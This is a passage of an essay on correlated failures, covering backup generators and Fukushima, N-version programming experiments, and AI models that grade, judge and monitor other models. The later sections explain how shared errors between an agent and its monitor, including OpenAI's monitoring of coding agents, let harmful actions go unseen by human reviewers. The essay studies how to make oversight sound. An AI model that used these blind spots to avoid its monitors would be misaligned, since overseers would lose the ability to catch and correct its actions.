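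The prior for a pair of components was 4.1% when analysts based it on data from 1991–2005, and 2.05% when they used data from 1997–2015. An estimate for a rarely used pump can therefore fall by half without anyone learning anything new about that pump. Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become increasingly hard to make, and think engineers may need a new method.

### Causes missing from the records

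More data of the same kind would not solve every problem, because alpha factors reflect only the causes of failure that have already occurred. The NRC points out that a design fault could be very likely to disable a whole group and still have a low alpha factor if it had rarely appeared in the records.

The way analysts group equipment also limits which shared failures they can find. In 1998, two kinds of emergency water pump failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. An electric motor drove one kind and a steam turbine the other, but the packing that sealed the pumps failed in both. The NRC nevertheless recommends against explicitly modelling shared parts in such different pumps, because there are too few cases to produce a useful estimate. It tells analysts to treat the possibility of a shared failure as an uncertainty instead.

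The NRC's models also mostly leave out joint failures of similar equipment in different systems, and the NRC acknowledges that this understates the risk. Some models include joint failures across neighbouring reactors. In a preliminary review of 341 joint failures from 1989 to 2021, only about 10% involved similar components at more than one reactor, so the NRC now tells analysts to multiply the ordinary factors by 0.1 in such cases. This seems reasonable for everyday breakdowns, but a large flood can reach several systems and reactors within minutes.

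### Fukushima Daiichi

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station were running, and all three shut down automatically. They still needed cooling, because nuclear fuel continues to give off heat after a shutdown.

The earthquake brought down transmission towers and cut off the outside electricity supply. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the emergency diesel generators started as intended, but the tsunami then flooded generators, switchboards and other equipment. Every unit except Unit 6 lost all its alternating-current power. *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* (Suzuki, 2026), which introduces the report of an independent inquiry held ten years after the accident, also describes seawater pouring over the seawall and flooding the underground switchboard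 and generators.

After the flood, only one of the plant's thirteen emergency generators could supply power. Water got into some of them. Others needed seawater for cooling, and their pumps stood on the shore, 4 metres above sea level according to TEPCO, which ran the plant. Two air-cooled generators, serving Units 2 and 4, stood on the ground floor of a separate building. They might have kept working, but their switchboards were in the basement, which flooded.

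The generator that survived belonged to Unit 6. It was air-cooled, so it did not need the pumps on the shore, and it stood in its own building on higher ground further inland. The ground was 13 metres above sea level at Units 5 and 6 and 10 metres at Units 1 to 4. TEPCO estimated that the tsunami was about 13 metres high and that it flooded the area around the main buildings to a depth of 1.5 to 5.5 metres at Units 1 to 4, but less than 1.5 metres at Units 5 and 6. Staff also used the generator to supply Unit 5, and both reactors were safely cold nine days later.

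Unit 1 lost all its cooling. Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by steam from the reactor, which could run without the flooded electrical supply. The pumps kept Unit 2 cool for almost three days and Unit 3 for about a day and a half. Eventually they stopped too, and the fuel in all three reactors melted.

A fourteenth or fifteenth generator in the same basements would have made no difference. A better estimate of β from ordinary breakdowns would not have helped either, because the plant had run for forty years without a flood like this one. Engineers usually analyse floods separately, by estimating how high the water could rise and working out which equipment it would reach. That method can deal with a cause that has never occurred at the plant, if someone estimates the height correctly and acts on the answer.

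The Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations judged the precautions against tsunamis inappropriate. TEPCO had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers doubted the assumptions behind the figure. They asked outside experts to study the question and left the generators and switchboards where they were.

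## Independent designers who make the same mistakes

A second generator helps when a bearing wears out in the first, because two bearings rarely wear out on the same day. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not wear, and a second copy contains the same mistakes, so both copies give the same wrong answer to the same input. In the beta-factor model, this means β is 100%.

In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams (N of them) separately write the same program from the same specification, the document that sets out what the program must do. All the versions run on the same input, and a simple voting program passes on the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

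Engineers were using simpler forms of the idea by the mid-1980s. Two different programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Some supporters expected each version to need less testing, and someone suggested that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order.

These hopes depended on the assumption that teams working separately would produce programs that fail independently, which Avizienis called the "fundamental conjecture" of the method. A manager can keep the teams apart, but independent failure is a statistical property of the finished programs. It means that learning that one program has failed on an unknown input does not change the chance that another fails on it too.

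### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 final-year undergraduates and graduate students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, to each write a program for a simple missile-defence system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students all used the same specification and programming language, and were told not to discuss the work with one another.

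Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases differed for each program so that the test would not remove a shared mistake from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, and even the worst was correct on 99%. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs:

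| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs. This figure follows from the programs' individual failure rates, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post, also gives it. Knight and Leveson measured the gap with the statistic

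z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the observed number of joint failures, n is the number of inputs, and P is the chance, under independence, that at least two programs fail on a given input. A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The result was 100.51.

A shared teacher or a conversation between students cannot explain this, because programs from different universities failed on the same inputs. For example, one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

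Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Mathematically this makes no difference, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, and the cosine barely changes when the angle is near zero. The cosines of 0° and 1° are 1 and 0.99985, so a program that rounds to three decimal places treats the two angles as equal. The programs also had to test whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case.

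Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the students' mathematics, not on the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to improve. About half the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, then traced the failures back to the code. Some programmers had made the same logical error. Others had made errors that looked unrelated, but their programs failed on the same inputs because some special cases are easy to get wrong in several parts of the calculation. A reviewer who looked only for identical mistakes would miss some of the correlated failures.

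### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis, by then at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. The programmers were students on a university course and had no required development method. The critics considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software, and thought a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. In their own study of flight-control software, which had a 64-page specification, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

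Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They said that the UCLA studies had also used students, and that the failure rates in those studies, where reported, were much higher than their own. The 200 test cases only determined whether a program was accepted into the experiment, and the students had already tested their own programs by then. Their specification was short because it left out all advice on how to solve the problem. The UCLA specification was long partly because it prescribed algorithms, which made the programs more alike.

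Their most important reply concerned the 82 faults. Counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, and the UCLA group had not published a test of independence. A NASA group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had run one on 20 programs from four universities and had also rejected independence.

The critics had therefore not shown that a stricter method would remove the joint failures, but they were right that a few hundred lines of student code are a poor guide to a large industrial project. Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might produce different results, though they suspected that students' mistakes would be more random than professionals' and so overlap less. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with a student who had none.

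Majority voting did reduce failures in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never said it was useless. A single program failed on average once in 1,400 inputs, while three programs with a majority vote failed about once in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, three with a vote would have failed about once in 900,000. The figures for three programs are averages over every possible group of three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some of the groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

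### Why separate work does not make failures independent

A year before the experiment was published in full, Eckhardt and Lee, two researchers at NASA, explained how such a result could arise even if the teams had no contact. Their paper *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) starts from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. They consider all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification, and define the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), as the proportion of those programs that fail on it.

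Two teams who work separately are like two random draws from this population. On a particular input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), exactly as independence requires. But nobody knows in advance which input will come up, so the chance that matters is the average over all inputs:

chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

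Suppose half the inputs depend mainly on arithmetic, and 1% of programs fail on each of them. The other half depend on geometry, and 3% of programs fail on each. On average, two programs then both fail on 0.01% of the arithmetic inputs and 0.09% of the geometry inputs, or 0.05% of all inputs. A single program fails on 2% of inputs on average, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 2% × 2%, or 0.04%, of inputs.

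The teams have not influenced each other. But when one program fails, there is a 75% chance that the input was a geometric one, and this raises the chance that the other program fails from 2% to 2.5%. Difficulty plays the same part here as the common factor M in the one-factor model of loan defaults, and keeping the teams apart does not change how difficult the inputs are.

The gap is much wider when hard inputs are rare. If 99% of inputs never cause a failure and each of the other 1% causes one program in ten to fail, each program fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs, rather than once in a million as they would if their failures were independent.

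Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they tried distributions they considered reasonable. In one, a single program fails on average once in 5,000 inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. If programs failed independently, five versions would be enough to reduce the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

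Extra versions can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs will fail on it 65% of the time.

### When what is hard for one is easy for another

Eckhardt and Lee draw every program from one population, as if all the teams found the same things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or different ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function. For one program written with method A and another with method B,

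chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance measures whether the two methods find the same inputs hard. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. In the arithmetic and geometry example, suppose that programs written with method B fail on 3% of the arithmetic inputs and 1% of the geometric ones, the reverse of method A:

| | Both fail on an arithmetic input | Both fail on a geometry input | Both fail overall |
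|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs use method A | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| One uses A and the other B | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Independent failures | – | – | 0.04% |

The two programs in the mixed pair fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, although neither program is more reliable than before. This would hold even if the teams talked to each other, as long as talking did not change which inputs each team found hard.

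The model shows that this is possible, but it can't be used to identify which methods have opposite weaknesses. Airbus required different methods for the flight-control software of its A320. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted contact between its software and system engineers. That contact was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, which every version would have shared.

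### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers can settle the matter by testing the finished programs together if the required reliability is moderate. Littlewood and colleagues give the number of failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence in a given failure rate, which is roughly 4.6 divided by that rate. A claim of one failure in 10,000 demands on the system therefore requires about 46,000 tests. The computerised protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England went through a test of that size.

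Aircraft must meet a far stricter standard, usually about a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. By the same rule, a single system would have to run without failure for more than 500,000 years.

Supporters of N-version programming hoped to avoid this by testing each version to a modest standard and multiplying the failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show why that does not help. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, a majority vote fails about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose the versions fail together once in ten million hours. Someone who tested them for a century would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might conclude that the failures were independent. The true failure rate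 would be more than 300 times the claimed rate.

The tester would need to measure the rate of joint failure directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence in moderately reliable programs, but that no feasible experiment can establish it at the level of reliability aircraft require. Aircraft with diverse software are not necessarily unsafe. When Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the record in 2001, no crash of such an aircraft had been traced to a design fault in that software, but the record was far too short to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion.

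### Versions written by AI models

Cost was the other obstacle to N-version programming, since five versions need five teams. AI models can now write dozens of versions cheaply, and in 2026 three groups of researchers tested whether such versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with the original specification, but replaced the students with coding agents, which are AI models equipped to write, run and correct programs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases. On a million inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 joint failures, but there were 429 (z = 29.2).

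Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same two conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If two points are 10 apart and the third lies 1 away from the middle of the line between them, a circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of 13. Using a different programming language often made no difference. In 81 pairs of programs written in different languages, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

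Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million inputs for one program to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the failures by individual programs came from one very bad program, which any two good ones could outvote. When two of the three shared the circle mistake, voting could not correct it, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

Results from one specification may not hold for others. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them small or no longer recent, on 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24% when one model wrote all five. Changing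 the prompt made little difference. The failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest values allowed, as we would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The best evidence for Littlewood and Miller's more hopeful case comes from pairing AI models with people. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, collected thousands of programs that people had submitted to a contest website before AI models were in common use. They compared these with programs by 14 models for the same three tasks. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed, and compared its reliability with that of a single program. The table gives the improvement for two of the tasks:

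| | First task, each program fails once in 10,000 inputs | Second task, each program fails once in 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs by people | 168 times | 212 times |
| Two programs by AI models | 3,345 times | 119 times |
| One of each | 6,342 times | 407 times |
| Independent failures | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |

Mixed pairs did best on both tasks, but still worse than they would have if their programs failed independently, and much worse on the second task. In some other comparisons on the first task, they did better than independence would predict. Almeida and colleagues warn that such results can be misleading when the programs are this reliable, because a single remaining type of fault may determine them.

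The first task also shows how the difference can arise. A program receives two whole numbers and has to examine every number between them. On each of 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs, about 43% of the programs written by people failed, compared with only about 2.5% of those written by the leading commercial models. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 inputs, so many people probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Smaller AI models that anyone can download had trouble with the same inputs as people.

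## AI models that check other AI models

A program written by a person and one written by an AI model make a good pair when they fail on different inputs. Developers who use one AI model to check another also hope that the two models fail on different inputs.

AI models grade other models' finished answers, select text for them to train on, and score their attempts during training, which teaches them to produce whatever scores well. They also monitor other models' work. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the records of the company's coding agents after each session, including their reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. If neither the agent nor the monitor recognizes that an action is harmful, the reviewers never hear about it.

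### What agreement is worth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, a larger group is more likely to be right. Kohli points out that panels of AI judges rely on the same logic.

Suppose two models each judge true-or-false claims correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of claims and both are wrong on 4%. They agree on 68% of claims and are right in 94% of those cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are right on 72% of claims and both are wrong on 12%. They agree on 84% of claims but are right in only 86% of those cases. Someone who saw only the verdicts would probably find the second pair more reassuring, because the two models disagree half as often.

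Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the simplest kind of agreement, in which one model answers the same question many times. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers, 50 for each question they tried. On graduate-level science questions with four options, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of trials, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those trials. For every model and set of questions, consistent answers were somewhat more likely to be right than inconsistent ones. But GPT-4.1 was more consistent than its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, and no more accurate.

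### The same wrong answers

Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their overall agreement says little about shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models had got wrong. They used the published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their test results:

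| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even a class of students would probably agree on wrong answers more often than if they had chosen at random. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters when one model checks another, because the checker will still approve the tempting wrong answer.

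Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which pairs of models would agree. On Hugging Face, models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same underlying architecture 8 points more often. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. They estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies shared a wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

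These features left much of the variation unexplained. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who compared the two models' answers to those questions would almost never have seen a disagreement that pointed to an error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured likeness in a way that allows for accuracy. They call their measure CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

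CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if they had the same accuracies as the real pair but were independent. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option a third of the time when both were wrong, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions overall. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Two models that are each right only half the time would agree on 33.3% of questions by chance, so 80% agreement would give them a CAPA of 0.70. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that split their probability between the same two options count as similar even if they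 choose differently.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike. Similarity rose only slightly with the difficulty of the question, so difficulty may not fully explain the trend, as it would if good models missed only the hardest questions, which everyone misses, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. Goel and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as preliminary, and the cause of the trend remains open.

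### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes distort grades in a predictable direction. A judge model without an answer key grades against its own answers, so it accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake and rejects a right answer if its own would differ. Kim and colleagues found that judges scored models weaker than themselves too high and stronger models too low. Scores were often most inflated for models from the judge's own company.

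Leaving a model out of the ranking it judges does not solve this. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. They measured the models' true accuracy separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

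Each of the nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like its own. Some of this was fair, because the models most like a good judge tend to be good themselves. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained for every judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports a related bias in panels that choose the better of two answers. Judges from all four model families in the study favoured their own family.

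Similarity between models also limits what one can teach another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones already trained on the task, using twelve pairs of models and fifteen tasks. On average, the larger models improved from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before this training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy between the two models. Goel and colleagues could not test the cause directly, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing how good it is.

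### Nine judges and two votes

A panel of AI judges should help if the judges make mistakes independently of each other. Kohli gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered the same question for each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

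The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. The formula for the effective number of judges makes nine such judges worth 2.2 independent ones, and no panel with the same correlation, however large, could be worth more than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the people had chosen the "correct" answer, so these errors may be due more to the items than to the judges. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

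The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of them. Kohli calculates that if their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about one time in 5,000.

Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
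| The same, with other sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation of an event | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge beat the panel on three tasks and nearly tied with it on the fourth. A panel can do worse than its best judge because the other eight can make the same mistake and outvote that judge when it is right. But a user without an answer key can't tell which judge is best. Individual judges scored between 64% and 72% on the first task, so using the panel at least avoided the risk of choosing a bad one.

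The last column adjusts for differences in item difficulty, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. An item that is easy for people but hard for AI models would count as easy, so shared difficulty may explain more of the gap than the calculation suggests.

None of the obvious fixes helped much. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors to 0.46. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The correlation was highest, at 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

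Human annotators did better, and ten of them were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the first three tasks. Kohli estimated this by simulation, drawing ten answers at random from the hundred for each item as if the annotators were interchangeable. The comparison also favors people because their own most common answer is the answer key, so a mistake that most of them share is not counted as an error. Careless slips make people more independent of one another without making them better judges.

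Adding more models does not seem to help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same kinds of task and found them worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes by Kohli's measure. Other measures give higher numbers. One tests how well a panel reproduces the split in people's answers, such as 60%, 30% and 10% across three options, instead of just naming the most popular answer. By that measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people. Kohli's figure of two votes therefore applies to verdicts that are simply right or wrong.

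Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer often lost the vote.

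### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All these measurements require the correct answers, which an overseer usually does not have. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a way to detect some shared errors without the correct answers.

Researchers can test AI models for shared errors by giving each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and researchers can prove this without knowing which claim is true.

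Gorbett and colleagues call it *false agreement* when two models accept the same false claim. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each made up of a true claim and a false one that contradicts it, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, they also accept the true claim, so the test detects the contradiction. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the test can't distinguish them from correct ones.

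Cleverer use of the same verdicts cannot recover the four. If the true claim in a pair were false and the false one true, the models' answers would be the same, but their shared error would be a shared success. Any method for telling these cases apart has to assume something extra, such as that the models err independently, which is what is in doubt.

How much the test catches depends on the checker. Gorbett and colleagues tried it on fifteen models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The test caught 71–98% of false agreements when they asked the models directly whether each claim was true. But these models tended to say yes to everything, and so often contradicted themselves. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the test caught 30–78%. A model trained to answer opposites consistently would hardly ever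 contradict itself, so the test would miss nearly all its errors.

The two statements also have to contradict each other. "Some birds can fly" and "some birds cannot fly" are both true, so two models that accept both have made no mistake.

On three of the datasets, after the same correction, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The test alone could show that at least 2–11% were false, which is still a substantial share.

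### More diverse checkers or more accurate ones

Goel and colleagues conclude that AI oversight needs models that differ more from one another, as does Kohli. Gorbett and colleagues doubt that choosing models from different families achieves much, and their results suggest that accuracy often matters more.

They tested this on five datasets with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rise came from two families with only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them,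 false agreement with the second probe stayed at 8.4%.

Switching from written answers to the first kind of probe had a larger effect. After a correction for how often each method gave a yes, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. It fell because the probes were wrong less often, although their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. But the probes had an advantage, because the researchers had trained them on labelled examples, while the models answered without any practice.

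The formula for joint failure shows why both sides can be right. It adds the overlap that independent errors would produce, p₁p₂, to the extra overlap due to correlation. In the table, one model checks another, and the figures give the chance that both make the same mistake:

| | Each model is wrong 20% of the time | Each model is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.3 | 8.8% | 0.31% |
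| Correlation halved to 0.15 | 6.4% | 0.16% |
| Checker's error rate halved | 5.6% | 0.22% |
| Checker's error rate halved, but correlation rises to 0.45 | 7.4% | 0.32% |

When mistakes are common, as in the first column, many joint failures are coincidences. Accuracy helps more there, because a more accurate checker reduces coincidences and diversity doesn't. When mistakes are rare, nearly all joint failures come from correlation. Halving the correlation then nearly halves them, whereas halving the checker's error rate cuts them by only about 30%. With a starting correlation of 0.3, the two changes help equally when each model is wrong about 12% of the time.

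The probes in Gorbett and colleagues' comparison were wrong about a fifth of the time, so they fall in the range where accuracy matters more. A checker that looks for rare failures in very good models could fall in the range where it matters less. Such a checker also calls for caution because Kim and colleagues, and separately Goel and colleagues, found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If a better checker's errors are also more like those of the model it checks, the improvement can disappear entirely, as in the bottom row.

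Choosing models from different companies is also a poor substitute for measuring how diverse they are. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, false agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a far wider spread than the average difference between model families. Li and colleagues tested choosing by measurement, starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing at most two. This made the panel considerably more diverse on all four of their datasets, and more accurate by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and the replacements between fifteenth and thirty-second, so the panel had gained little from having several strong judges that made the same mistakes. However, they chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of these small gains may be luck.

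Diversity among checkers is worth having if they are about equally good, but it can also reduce accuracy too much if some are weaker. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) formed every possible group of three from fifteen models. On a hard set of questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. But when Chen mixed models of similar accuracy, they were about 2.7 points more accurate than repeated answers from the single best model.

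### When every model is wrong

With three or more models, as with Babbs and Johnson's loans, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, if either exactly one model or all three miss each question. They could also never all be wrong at once, if either two models or none miss each question. Comparing the models two at a time would not distinguish these cases.

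Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of mathematics problems and found that all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of them. A statistical model of the kind lenders use for joint defaults, fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models, predicted 2.1%. The measured rate is based on only 17 problems that every model got wrong, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote among the models or system for choosing between them could have got those 17 problems right.

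How often all models fail together also depends on the form of the question. Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions, first with four answer options and then without. With the options, there was no question that every model got wrong, but without them there were ten. When dozens of models choose from four options, one of them may well be right by luck. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from short questions with a few fixed answers, and this result suggests that such tests understate how often all models fail on open-ended work. However, Chen used five AI models to mark the open answers, and they may have had shared errors of their own.

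A monitor that reads a coding agent's records has no list of options to choose from either, and often there is no agreed answer. The few studies of less tidy tasks also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges marked answers to health questions against written criteria. When one judge had made an error, three others repeated it 56% of the time, about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had models predict which of two versions would do better in a real trial. Judges that differed in model or instructions agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the trial results.

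*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to real oversight, in which one model audited findings that others had proposed. Every model received the same evidence on 300 claims from fact-checking organisations. Changing the auditor to a larger model, or to one from another family, did not make the verdicts more reliable or more independent of a separate judge's. Larger models were not always more accurate either. As a single judge, a 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family on 156, mainly because the larger model declined to decide much more often.

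Many of the models in these studies are older than those now in use. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, and Goel and colleagues' judges date from 2024. Chen's results show that newer models still fail together, but not whether the correlation between any two models' errors has changed since. There is also little evidence on models that judge another model's work. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models fixed claims written by someone else, and they warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what the other has produced.

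## What the bodies and methods that oversee AI have in common

Developers rarely rely on a single safety measure for an advanced AI system. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans to prevent misuse. Private groups and public bodies then check the developers' work. As with a power station's generators, the value of these layers depends on how many one event could disable.

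### Seven techniques and what could defeat them

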